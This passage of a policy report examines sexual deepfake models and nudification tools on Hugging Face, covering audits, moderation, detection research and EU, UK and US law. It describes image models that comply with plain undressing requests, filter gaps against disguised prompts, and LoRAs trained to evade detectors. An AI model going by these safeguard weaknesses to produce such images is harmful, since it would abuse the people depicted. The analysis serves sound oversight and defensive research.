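404 Media identified the models with a spreadsheet from Wagner and Cetinic, which listed each deleted model's name, its old address on Civitai and its hash. An exact copy of a file has the same hash even if it is renamed, so Hugging Face could have found unaltered copies by comparing such a list with the files on its servers. Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's repeated requests for comment or to questions about whether it planned to moderate the models.

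The models were still up more than a week later, when Transformer published its own investigation. It described material that the policy clearly forbids, including a model made to produce sexual pictures of an actress who looked like a teenager. A reverse image search on the sample pictures returned photographs of her as a child. The model had been on the site for almost five months, since well before Civitai's ban. The description of a video model of the same actress referred to a film released when she was 15. Dozens of other models had file names that advertised pornographic images of female celebrities.

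Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told Transformer that staff were "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines", including content that people reported. She invited journalists to report violations through the site or by email. She did not answer when Transformer asked whether the company looked for such models itself or relied on others to find them.

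Transformer then sent Hugging Face links to every model in its article. By 24 July the company had removed some of them, but others remained, including the video model. Hugging Face had not banned the most prolific uploaders, whose accounts still offered many other models for sexual deepfakes of celebrities and influencers.

By then the company knew where each model was, so the bland names cannot explain why some stayed up. Its moderators may have decided that some did not break the rules. The video model, for example, did not have an explicit file name, although many others in its folder did. Leaving the accounts open is harder to defend. One uploader's profile mentioned the effort to archive Civitai's models, and a moderator who had found several prohibited files from one person could have checked that person's other uploads.

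The problem continued into 2026. According to WIRED, Transformer reported in June that Hugging Face hosted more than a dozen tools for making sexual deepfakes of prominent politicians. Benjamin Shultz of the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, told WIRED that dozens of models still named real people. Their sample pictures were suggestive rather than nude, and Shultz thought the uploaders had realised that more explicit ones might attract moderators' attention.

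### Australia's intervention

In late 2025 the Australian regulator eSafety got Hugging Face to change its terms. It had warned the company that Australians were downloading models from the site and using them to make CSAM, including images of real children and of survivors of abuse. eSafety compared model hubs to app stores, which control access to software that others have written.

Hugging Face responded with new terms that require users, before uploading anything, to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. eSafety said the terms bind all account holders. ConductAtlas lists the clause as one for Australian users, but the sentence it quotes does not mention any country.

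The company must enforce these terms when a user's report or its own checks reveal a breach. If it fails to act, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. In the same announcement, eSafety reported that a British company had already withdrawn three nudification services from Australia after an official warning in September. The services had been getting about 100,000 visits a month there.

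The change has two weaknesses. Hugging Face only has to act on breaches it knows about, so if it seldom looks for them, it will have fewer to deal with. The duty covers CSAM and terrorism but not NCII of adults, so a woman whose colleague nudifies her photograph benefits only if precautions against CSAM or terrorism also happen to stop him.

It is also unclear what "appropriate steps" means for an ordinary uploader. The maker of a nudification model could at least be expected not to publish it. But someone who shares a general image editor can't stop others from adapting it, for the same reasons that developers can't.

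### What AI Forensics found

Bouchaud and Semenzin published their audit on 28 July 2026. They examined the code of popular Spaces, tested the models behind some of them, and recorded what people asked for. They limited their criticism to sexual images of real people made without consent, and did not oppose pornography itself.

The code review covered nearly 500 Spaces that produced images or video, drawn from the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories on 25 June, up to 100 in each. An AI model, GLM-5.2, read their source code and looked for filters. It found evidence that about 15 Spaces (3%) checked their output, mostly with Stable Diffusion's safety checker. None checked the user's instruction or photograph.

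The absence of a filter matters only if the model can produce sexual images, so the researchers tested the models behind the image-editing Spaces that ranked highest in Hugging Face's search. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a six-word request to undress her. Seven of the top nine models complied. The researchers had not tried to disguise the request or get around any safeguard, and WIRED noted that most of the tools were presented as general image editors.

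To learn what people use such tools for, Bouchaud and Semenzin put their own image-editing Spaces on the site. These looked functional but always returned an error message instead of a picture. Over a week, they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Google's AI model Gemma 4 classified the requests, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. The table converts their percentages into approximate numbers.

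| Requests | Share reported | Approximate number | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 | 73% |
| To undress or sexualise the person in the photograph | 83% of sexual requests | 655 | 61% |
| The same, where that person was a woman | 95% of the row above | 622 | 58% |
| Sexual, targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 | 4.9% |
| Showing a recognisable person | 3.6% of all requests | 39 | 3.6% |

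The targets were even less often famous than those on the 4chan board, where celebrities made up nearly half.

A simple nudity filter would not have caught some requests. Users asked the Spaces to add bodily fluids to a picture or put a clothed woman in a sexual pose. Semenzin told WIRED that some abuse involved removing Muslim women's hijabs.

The researchers also found pages on Hugging Face that compared nudification services by price, how well they preserved the victim's face and how accurate the invented body looked. WIRED reported that some pages promoting such services disappeared after it contacted the company, though it could not tell whether its questions were the reason.

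### How reliable are the figures?

The results on the models are the most reliable, because anyone can repeat the test and the request was as simple as possible. However, they cover only nine prominent models, and one picture and one request are weak evidence of how often each model would comply.

The code review could have missed some safeguards. A Space that sends pictures to an outside service may rely on that service's filter, which would not appear in the Space's own code. Some Spaces may also use models that draw nudity badly. Bouchaud and Semenzin excluded private Spaces and those that require permission, and acknowledge that their AI reviewer could have made mistakes. But such errors would have to be very common to change the conclusion that most authors add no filter.

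The request figures are less certain. To protect users' privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or IP addresses, so they could not count how many people sent the 1,081 requests. Some users may have reworded their requests and tried again after seeing the error message, and removing duplicates would not have caught these attempts. A few people could therefore account for many of the sexual requests.

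Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound for Spaces of this kind because they did not advertise theirs as sexual. That is a reasonable guess, but the figure could also be too high. People who want to remove a background can use dozens of mainstream editors, while people whose requests those editors have refused have more reason to try an unfamiliar Space. The data cover only a week on a few newly created Spaces, so they cannot show what happens on all the others.

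The figure for minors is especially sensitive to error because an AI model, Gemma, judged age and the group is small. If Gemma had mistaken 2% of the adults in sexual requests for children, that would account for about 15 of the 53 cases. It may also have mistaken some children for adults. In a later note, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) put the share at up to 4.5% of all requests, or about 49, without explaining the difference.

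A request to undress someone is also not proof of NCII, because the researchers could not tell how many of the photographs showed real people, and a few users may have uploaded pictures of themselves. But this was the first record of what people ask Spaces to do, and even if half the sexual requests were harmless or repeated, the rest would still make up more than a third of the total.

### Could Hugging Face filter its Spaces?

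WIRED reported that Hugging Face did not respond to numerous questions about its moderation. Two days later, in a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan wrote, citing WIRED, that the company had acknowledged a "gap" in how many developers of image-editing tools adopt safeguards, and had argued that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible.

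Filtering Spaces is difficult because a Space can contain almost any program, so no single place in the code receives every instruction and outputs every picture. Bouchaud nevertheless told WIRED that the company could "easily filter what is coming in and coming out".

A week after the audit, AI Forensics announced a prototype that tests Spaces from the outside. It submits a picture of a person to a Space, then uses face-comparison software to check whether the person is still recognisable in the result and a classifier to check whether the result is sexual. It flags the Space only if both are true. A nude picture of an invented person does not count, so the method can separate fictional adult content from likely NCII better than a nudity filter can, though it cannot determine whether a real person consented.

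Bouchaud and Faddoul also addressed the objection that Spaces contain arbitrary code. Of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces at the time, 83% used Gradio, a framework that lets other software send requests to nearly any program built with it. One automated system can therefore test most of these Spaces. The prototype found several that could undress people.

The researchers did not report how many Spaces they tested or how often the prototype was wrong. Its results depend on where they set the threshold for a matching face and on what they count as sexual. The prototype also misses sexual pictures of celebrities that a model makes from a name alone, because there is no original photograph to compare them with. A Space's creator might also change it after a test.

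The prototype tests Spaces from time to time rather than checking every picture they produce, so it does not directly refute Hugging Face. The company may be right that it cannot check every picture while still allowing arbitrary code. But it could instead test the popular image editors, tell the developers of those that undress people to add a filter, and close the ones whose developers refuse. AI Forensics' project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), argues that such a system would substantially reduce the risk. Removing every Space that can undress people would be much harsher, since it would take away most of the leading image editors from people who use them to restore old photographs.

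### A filter for authors to add

Hugging Face seems to have chosen to make filtering easier for authors. In August 2026, an account that apparently belongs to its machine learning and society team published a small program that estimates the risk that a prompt would produce NCII. hfmlsoc's *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1* explains that new laws, including in the EU, were beginning to require such safeguards. The team designed the program to run quickly on weak hardware, so that authors could add it without slowing down their Spaces.

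To train it, the team needed examples of abusive instructions. Large open-weight models refused to write them, so the team used a version of Grok.

The team tested an improved version, hfmlsoc's *ncii-guard-v02*, on 980 instructions, 70 of which were requests for NCII. At one setting it caught 60 of the 70 and wrongly flagged nine of the 910 harmless ones. If it had performed equally well on the requests that AI Forensics collected, it would have caught about 560 of the 655 attempts to undress or sexualise someone, and wrongly flagged about four of the other requests.

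The filter would almost certainly have done worse on those requests. It works only in English, and the requests came in 33 languages. When the team disguised the wording of abusive instructions in various ways, the filter missed 30% of them. It also doesn't process the photograph, so it cannot detect that someone is a child unless the instruction describes them as one. The team recommends using the filter to flag requests for human review, not to block them automatically.

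Even a filter with these faults would stop many people who type a plain request, and AI Forensics needed only a plain request to undress a woman with seven of nine models. The bigger weakness is that the filter is optional, and the author of a Space meant for nudification has no reason to use it. People downloaded the improved version 31,271 times in one month, but downloads do not show how many Spaces run it.

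### Checking stored models

None of these methods works directly on a model that Hugging Face stores but does not run. The company could download a LoRA, combine it with a suitable base model and generate test pictures, but this takes computing power for every file, and testing for CSAM this way would be unlawful.

Matching hashes avoids both problems but finds only exact copies of known models. Searching titles and descriptions takes few resources, and it would have found the files with openly pornographic names in Transformer's investigation but not the files named "Test model".

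*Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (Budd, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check unknown models without generating any images. The goal is to detect whether someone fine-tuned a model on illegal images, even if that person has hidden the words that prompt the model to produce them. The method combines evidence including the model's weights, its numerical representations of words, and the path it follows as it removes noise. A hub could in principle run such checks when someone uploads a file.

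The researchers call the framework promising but leave controlled experiments to future work, so nobody yet knows how many harmful models it would catch or how many harmless ones it would flag. With almost three million models on the site, a false-alarm rate of 1% would wrongly flag nearly 30,000. Because the approach looks for traces of illegal training images, it could also miss a model that can produce CSAM but was trained only on lawful images.

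Hugging Face therefore has no single reliable test for stored models, but it has enough partial tests to find much of what journalists found by hand, particularly if it also reviews the other uploads of anyone who breaks the rules.

### After the audit

The audit led to political pressure in the United States and France. Hassan, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, on 30 July and requested answers by 20 August. She asked how the company reviewed Spaces before they became public, how many it had identified as capable of producing NCII, and how many it had removed. She also asked what it had tried before concluding that platform-wide filtering was impossible, and how victims could report tools used against them. The letter does not impose a penalty.

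Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content. The referral is a request to investigate and does not establish that the company broke the law. Bouchaud and Semenzin stated that they drew no legal conclusions. An EU ban on nudification systems has since taken effect, on 2 December.

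The content policy seems to have stayed the same for at least a while after the audit. ConductAtlas recorded no change to it between 22 August and 21 October.

On 3 September the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that the site would remain open and keep supporting open-weight models from every developer. He also said that Nvidia could help improve the platform's safety and its evaluation of models, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for 12.93 bln USD* (2026). This could mean testing Spaces for NCII, but "safety" and "evaluation" can equally refer to security or model performance.

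The purchase makes it harder to argue that moderation is too expensive, because Nvidia has the money and computing power to test popular Spaces regularly. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in keeping uploads easy, since it is, by its own account, the site's largest contributor of open models and data.

The old pattern was still visible that autumn in cybersecurity. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported on 11 November that the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others stayed up. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed.

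## Do models disappear when a platform removes them?

Many models stay available after a hub removes them, because other people and sites have already copied them. Removal still makes a model harder to come across and stops the hub from running it for users. Nobody has measured how many sexual images removal prevents. In the most closely related study, activity on other forums rose after a large deepfake site closed.

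### Who makes the copies

Hubs do much of the copying themselves, to enlarge their collections. Wang and colleagues found that four sites labelled 9,760 of the 23,947 entries in the survey (40.76%) as copies from elsewhere. One of the four, an archive that gathers models from other hubs, accounts for 8,318 of these. Without the archive, about 9% of entries were labelled as copies, so ordinary hubs copy from one another much less than the overall percentage suggests.

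Some uploaders also post their models on more than one hub, which attracts more users and keeps a model available if one hub deletes it. About 9% of the models had a description that linked to a copy on another hub.

The archive began as a way to preserve models that Civitai and other hubs had removed. It publishes no content policy or takedown procedure. It mostly provides descriptions and links, and relies on other companies to store the files. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the files to Hugging Face, where 424 accounts had uploaded them. Most of the folders had no description, so moderators had little to alert them to the files.

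### How many models survive removal

Of the archive's 8,318 entries, 997 (11.99%) were models that were no longer on Civitai but that people could still download. The paper's abstract gives 11.99% as a share of all the models surveyed, but 997 is about 4% of that total.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* reports a much higher share. Its researchers collected model links that users had posted on the 4chan board or in guides shared there, and found 1,451 working links to models described as sexual. Of these, 98.7% led to a single archive, which the researchers did not name. About 900 of the models there, or 63.0%, had disappeared from their original host at least once.

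The difference probably reflects the kinds of models people were sharing. About 60% of the sexual models on the board reproduced a particular person, which Civitai has banned since May 2025. Most models in the survey by Wang and colleagues were advertised for things Civitai allows, such as sexualised poses.

Neither percentage measures how many removed models survive, because both studies started from models that could be found. A model that had vanished completely would not appear in either. To calculate a survival rate, researchers would have to list every model that a hub had removed and check how many were still available somewhere. Some uploaders also delete their own models, and neither study explains how it distinguished these deletions from removals by moderators.

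In July 2025, 404 Media found 5,000 banned models on Hugging Face. In January 2025, 33,804 add-on files were flagged in Civitai's records as depicting real people, so as a rough minimum, about 15% of them may have reappeared on one other site within two months of the ban.

### The rush to copy in April 2025

People also copy models before a hub removes them. On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its content rules, the archive added hundreds of models from Civitai. Wang and colleagues do not give the number, but their percentages imply more than 570, nearly half of their survey's entries from that month.

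They describe this as a migration and suggest that the new rules influenced where developers published. Bulk copying is a more likely explanation, because every entry on the archive is a copy and one automated program could add hundreds in a day. Developers also kept using Civitai, where the survey found 451 new models in April and 446 in May.

Those two numbers are weak evidence that the rules had no effect on uploads. The survey continued until May 2026, and it would have missed any model Civitai deleted before the researchers searched. Most of the models it counted were of kinds the April rules still allowed.

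### Matching file fingerprints

A hub can use hashes to recognise exact copies of files it has already removed, even under new names, and this works on a very large scale. *ZipLLM* (2025), a paper on saving storage space, compared the hashes of 5.6 million model files on Hugging Face and found that about 1.18 million were exact duplicates. Most were probably harmless, since people often upload unmodified copies of popular models.

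A hash of this kind cannot show that two files are similar, because changing one number among billions produces a hash with no resemblance to the old one. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), a paper on tracing language models, notes that any change to the weights therefore defeats the method. People may make such changes without trying to hide anything. They save models at lower precision to fit them on cheaper hardware, and they merge LoRAs into checkpoints for convenience. The new file can make much the same pictures as the old one, but it has a different hash.

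Other fingerprints use patterns in the weights, which change less. *modelDNA* (2026) counts at least ten papers since 2024 describing signals that can survive fine-tuning, merging or lower precision. These methods estimate how closely two models are related, so someone has to set a threshold for a match. *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as the worst error a tool like this can make. That risk is considerable for image models, because a banned checkpoint and a harmless one may both descend from SDXL.

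### What a shared removal list would need

Wang and colleagues propose that hubs share the hashes of models they remove, track copies, and notify one another of removals. Child-protection organisations already share hashes of known CSAM images, but hubs agree less about which models to remove. A LoRA for explicit anatomy breaks LiblibAI's rules but not Hugging Face's. Each entry on a shared list would therefore have to give the reason for removal. Hubs could then act together against models of real people or of children in sexual contexts, without all adopting the strictest hub's ban on pornography.

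Hubs would also have to agree on who could add entries and what evidence an entry required. Otherwise, one moderator's mistake could remove a lawful model from every participating site. Makers would also need a way to appeal. Sites can safely act on an exact hash match automatically if the original decision was right, but a human should review a match based on similar weights. Hubs would have to restrict access to the list, because a public list of titles and addresses would help people find the models.

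An archive without a content policy has little reason to help remove models, but the companies that store its files might. About a quarter of the archive's entries in the survey relied on files at Hugging Face, which has content rules. If Hugging Face deleted the files that break those rules, some of those entries would stop working, though others list a second source.

### What removal still achieves

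A model that survives on an archive is harder to come across than one on a popular hub such as Civitai, which had 12 million to 13 million visitors a month in late 2024, according to Ghosh and colleagues. Removal probably deters people who would have tried a model only after seeing it on Civitai, though anyone determined to get it can look elsewhere. This is the most plausible benefit of removal, but neither of the two measurement studies compares a model's total downloads before and after. Entries on the archive average 23,023 downloads, against 1,549 on Civitai, but Wang and colleagues do not say whether the archive's figures include downloads from the original hosts.

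Removal also stops the hub from running the model on its own computers, so users need suitable hardware or another service. Wang and colleagues counted 3,930 models offered by two commercial API providers. Of these, 151 advertised the likeness of a real person and 1,517 matched entries on the archive. The providers do not publish how often customers use these models, and the study does not report how many of the 997 removed models were among them.

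Makers may lose income too, but nobody seems to have measured how much. Many sell through other sites and use the hubs to advertise. Wang and colleagues found 668 related models on three hubs, mostly for pornography and copyrighted characters. Nearly all of them linked to a service that had completed 914 commissions. Deleting the models would remove the advertisements but leave the service running. Ghosh and colleagues have records of requests on Civitai that offered payment, 84% of which ended with someone being paid. Their data stop in January 2025, so they could provide a baseline for a study of that year's bans.

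### What happened when a deepfake site closed

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studies a closely related case. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, and a week later one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes closed after losing a service provider. The paper treats the two events as one and tracks activity on three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025.

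They needed to estimate what would have happened on those forums otherwise. For each deepfake section, they took the forum's other pornographic sections and calculated a weighted average that had closely followed the deepfake section before the events. The estimated effect in week t is

Y_t − Σ w_j X_{j,t}

Y_t is the number of posts in the deepfake section, X_{j,t} is the number in comparison section j, and w_j is that section's weight. This method is called synthetic control.

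One forum's deepfake section received about 737 more posts a week than the method predicted, the request board on 4chan about 3,294 more, and a section for AI-generated images on the third forum about 103 more. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the events moved activity between sites without reducing it overall.

The increase looks too large to come only from users of the closed site. That site had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, though it may have been busier near the end. Better AI tools could explain some of the rise, since they would increase posts in deepfake sections but not in ordinary pornography sections. On the forum that gained 737 posts a week, the increase began in mid-March, before the vote. 4chan had been offline for much of April, and both of Civitai's 2025 bans came within a month of the vote.

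The study is therefore good evidence that the closure and the new law caused no large, lasting fall on these forums, but weaker evidence that they caused the rise. The study also concerns a site that distributed finished images. Removing a model could have a different effect because it takes away a tool for making new images.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe the wider research on bans as mixed. Some bans reduced activity on the site that imposed them, while others sent users to less visible places. The deepfake site that closed in 2025 had opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum.

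### How to measure the effect of removing models

The two surveys of models cannot show how many images people would have made without the removals, because they count models that exist. A better study would count new sexual images of people whose models a hub had removed, and compare them with images of similar people whose models were still up:

effect = (R_after − R_before) − (K_after − K_before)

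R is the number of images of people in the first group, and K is the number in the second. Subtracting the change in K accounts for anything that affects both groups, such as better software.

This method does not work well for Civitai's ban on real-person models, because the ban covered everyone at once and left no comparison group. But a hub with thousands of models to remove could delete them in random order while researchers counted new images on a fixed set of forums. No model would have to stay up longer than it took to clear the backlog.

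The researchers would also have to check whether users had switched targets. Suppose weekly images of the first group fell from 100 to 80, while those of the second rose from 100 to 120. The formula would give a reduction of 40, although the total had stayed at 200 and the abuse had only moved to other women, so the study would also have to report the total. It would still miss images that people never post, and it could not show the effect on private individuals, because few people make models of them.

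### Screening models before release

*From Celebrities to Anyone* recommends that hubs focus on stopping harmful models from being published, because a single copy is enough to keep a removed model available. Most hubs now rely on what uploaders disclose, but researchers have developed ways to examine the model itself.

*What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test whether a model has learned a particular concept, such as an actress's face. The method compares how the fine-tuned model and its base model remove noise from a few example pictures, without generating new images. It was more than 90% accurate, including on 690 models from Civitai, and ran 18 to 40 times faster than earlier methods. But the platform has to know whom to look for, so the method suits celebrities better than private people.

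Two newer methods need no list of names. They use the fact that one can write a LoRA's correction to a matrix as a sum of separate changes, with the strongest first:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v describes a kind of input the LoRA responds to, the matching u describes what the LoRA adds to the output, and σ is the strength of the change.

In *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) search for prompts that line up with the strongest v's. They generate pictures from the best candidates, with and without the LoRA, and choose the prompt whose LoRA pictures are consistent with one another and unlike the base model's. A moderator can then look at the result. In a test with one correct and one incorrect subject for each LoRA, the method had 98% precision and 98% recall. The researchers also trained LoRAs to hide the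 signal, and only 4% of those that still worked escaped detection.

They tested only LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, so the results may not apply to merged files or newer designs such as FLUX. They did not measure how long a search takes, and they warn that a failed search does not show that a LoRA is harmless. Because the last step generates pictures, a hub could not lawfully use the method to look for CSAM.

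*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using u₁ as a fingerprint of what the LoRA learned. Doubling a LoRA's strength doubles σ₁ but leaves u₁ the same, and the fingerprint also survived added noise and lower precision. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, tested it on detecting the age of the people a LoRA depicts, as a harmless substitute for detecting CSAM. How well it works on LoRAs trained on abuse material is not yet known.

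A screen is more useful when forbidden models are common. Suppose a screen catches 98% of forbidden models and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. If 15% of uploads reproduced real people, as on Civitai before the ban, 1,000 uploads would produce 147 correct flags and 17 wrong ones. If only 1% of uploads were forbidden, there would be about 10 correct flags and 20 wrong ones. Human review would then be essential, and many lawful uploads would have to wait for it.

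Even so, screening has a clear advantage over removal for models of real people, because it can block a model before thousands of users can copy it. An uploader rejected by one hub can try another, but the model then starts with a smaller audience. For models already in circulation, removal is the only option. Neither approach is proven to work against fine-tunes that undress whoever appears in a photograph. Such a model contains no particular person's face to detect, and all three screening methods were designed for models that make pictures from text.

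## What does the law now require of developers and hosts?

Most laws on sexual deepfakes apply to pictures and the people who make or share them, so they usually do not cover model files, which contain no pictures. Laws on tools are newer. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make NCII or CSAM, and companies that offer general image generators there must add reasonable safeguards. It is doubtful whether the ban covers a LoRA that a hobbyist shares for free. Hosts mainly have to act when someone reports illegal content.

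| What the law regulates | Main examples | Does it cover a model file with no pictures? |
|---|---|---|
| The image | CSAM laws in the US, EU and UK | Usually not, though some definitions include data that people can convert into an image |
| The person who makes or shares it | US crime of publishing NCII; UK crimes of creating and sharing it | No |
| The tool | EU ban; UK offence for CSAM generators; some US state laws | Sometimes, depending on its purpose and safeguards |
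| The host | US 48-hour removal duty; EU and UK rules on illegal content | Not under the US duty; in the EU and UK, only if the file itself is illegal |

### Making and sharing images

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent. It covers AI-generated images only if a reasonable viewer could not tell them from real ones, so a crude face-swap may fall outside it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish a fake carries up to 18 months if the victim is an adult and 30 months if the victim is a minor, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins (2025).

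The Act does not punish someone who makes a picture and keeps it private. It also does not cover uploading a LoRA, because a table of numbers does not depict anyone, but it could cover sexual sample pictures on the model's page. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs “Take It Down Act” Into Law* (2025) concludes that the criminal part seems aimed at people who post images, not at platforms. Prosecutors have also used it against whole websites. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced a criminal case over sites that allegedly published AI-generated NCII, and seized their domain names, according to ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026).

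State laws still apply alongside the Act. Skadden's *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images* (2025) reported that 30 states had laws that specifically address deepfake NCII.

British law goes further by punishing the making of a picture as well as the sharing of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The offence took effect in February 2026. A British user who posts a colleague's photograph on a request board can therefore commit a crime even if nobody replies.

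A model file might in some cases count as an image under CSAM law. American federal law, like the British law that Gorwa and Veale discuss, covers stored data that someone can convert into a picture. An ordinary image file fits that description well, but a model also needs a prompt and random noise, and can produce countless different pictures, so calling this "conversion" stretches the meaning of that word.

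### The EU's ban on tools

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material, including realistic images of invented children. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) summarises the ban as prohibiting AI-generated content, but the legal text targets the supply and use of the systems.

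The ban does not cover pictures of invented adults, or of bodies that are cartoonish or physically impossible. It also does not cover edits that do not make an existing intimate picture more explicit, such as a change of background.

A company may not offer a system whose intended purpose is to make the banned material. A nudification service for consenting adults could still be lawful, but under the regulation's explanatory recitals, which are not binding, it should collect reliable proof of consent from the person shown. An "I have permission" checkbox for the user would be unlikely to meet that standard.

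The ban also covers a general-purpose system if making such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Most of the image editors that AI Forensics tested on Hugging Face would probably meet the first condition, because they complied with a plain request to undress a woman.

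The recitals list possible safeguards, including cleaned training data, filters on prompts and output, usage restrictions and ways to report abuse. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A licence clause alone would not meet this test, because it does not affect what the model produces. Even Black Forest Labs might need to show regulators more than the relative failure rates it has published.

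Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the AI Act sets the maximum at the lower of the two. A nudification business with a turnover of €500,000 would therefore face a fine of at most €35,000, which it might treat as a cost of doing business.

The AI Act exempts individuals from its duties on users when their activity is purely personal, a clause reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*. Stanciuc's claim that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for the banned purpose is therefore too broad. If a man at home uses an app to make a fake nude of a neighbour, national criminal law probably applies instead. A separate EU directive requires member states to make it a crime by June 2027 to produce and publish sexual deepfakes that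 are likely to cause serious harm.

A related duty started on the same day. Providers of generative systems that were on the EU market before 2 August must now mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

### How the ban treats open models, fine-tunes and hubs

The ban applies to AI systems, which the AI Act distinguishes from AI models. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. On a strict reading, a developer who publishes only weights has not released a system. But according to the recitals, corrective measures should take account of how a system is distributed, for example as an open-source release. Lawmakers evidently expected the ban to cover some open releases, and the Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not extend to banned practices.

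Before the text was final, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) warned that a ban could make open-source developers liable for misuse by strangers. It called for protection for developers who took appropriate precautions. The safeguards test provides some of that protection, and the recitals add that the ban should not stop developers from improving what their systems can do.

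Much will depend on the words "significant technical modification". Training a model on thousands of sexual pictures probably qualifies, so the developer of the original model would not be responsible for the result. Deleting a safety checker takes only a small change to the code and probably does not qualify. Loading a LoRA that someone else has made is harder to classify, because it takes a few clicks but changes how the model behaves. If regulators consider it insignificant, nearly every popular open model fails the test, because other people have already made the LoRAs. If they consider it significant, developers have little reason to worry about adaptations. A sensible regulator might ask whether the system made such images easily with the components its provider supplied.

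Someone who fine-tunes a model and offers it in a nudification app is a provider in their own right, however little training they did. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one-third of the original training compute for taking on the separate duties of a general-purpose model provider, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A LoRA uses a tiny fraction of that compute, but its maker could still break the ban.

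Hobbyists have a better defence, because the AI Act counts a system as placed on the market only if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Someone who shares a single LoRA for fun is probably not engaged in commercial activity, though someone who sells commissions clearly is.

A hub's responsibility depends mainly on whether it stores a model or runs it. Civitai runs its own image generator and is responsible for that generator's safeguards. When it stores a file that someone else uploaded, the uploader places the file on the market, if anyone does. Responsibility is less clear for Spaces, which are programs that users write and Hugging Face runs. The user who wrote the program is the more obvious provider, but an authority might argue that Hugging Face shares the responsibility because it runs the program, especially for Spaces it promotes.

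### Tools in British and American law

The British government introduced an offence for CSAM generators in its Crime and Policing Bill in February 2025. It covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying anything made or adapted to create CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. "Anything" includes electronic information, so a LoRA can count even if it contains no pictures and has never produced one. A general image model does not count merely because someone could misuse it.

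In December 2025 the government also promised to ban the creation and supply of nudification tools, and the following month it said it would do so through the same bill. British offences often take effect some time after Parliament approves them, and the offence of creating intimate images took almost eight months. Anyone affected by the tool offences therefore needs to check when ministers brought each one into force.

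The EU and Britain have both tried to permit testing of whether models can produce CSAM. The EU regulation leaves member states' legal defences in place, and its recitals mention tests of a system's compliance. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved developers and child-protection organisations test models for this ability.

The United States has no federal ban on nudification tools, but a new Minnesota law bans nudification apps, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026). A California law signed in October 2025 lets victims and government lawyers sue companies that knowingly help deepfake pornography services operate. This could include a hosting company that keeps such a service online after receiving evidence of what the service does.

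Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 is less well known in this context because musicians campaigned for it to stop imitations of their voices. It allows lawsuits against anyone who knowingly distributes software whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's likeness without permission. A LoRA made to depict a real person fits that description almost exactly, and the law applies even if the images are not sexual.

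Another case from Tennessee may show whether existing law applies to developers. Michigan Public (2026) reports that three teenage plaintiffs have added Stability AI to a lawsuit against SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. They allege that an app used to make sexual images of them relied on Stability AI's tools. Their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser, say the complaint also alleges that Stability AI trained early models on a dataset known to contain CSAM. The plaintiffs would have to connect Stability AI to the harm through at least one other company and a criminal user. If they succeed, releasing open weights will become riskier even in states with no law on tools.

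### The American removal duty

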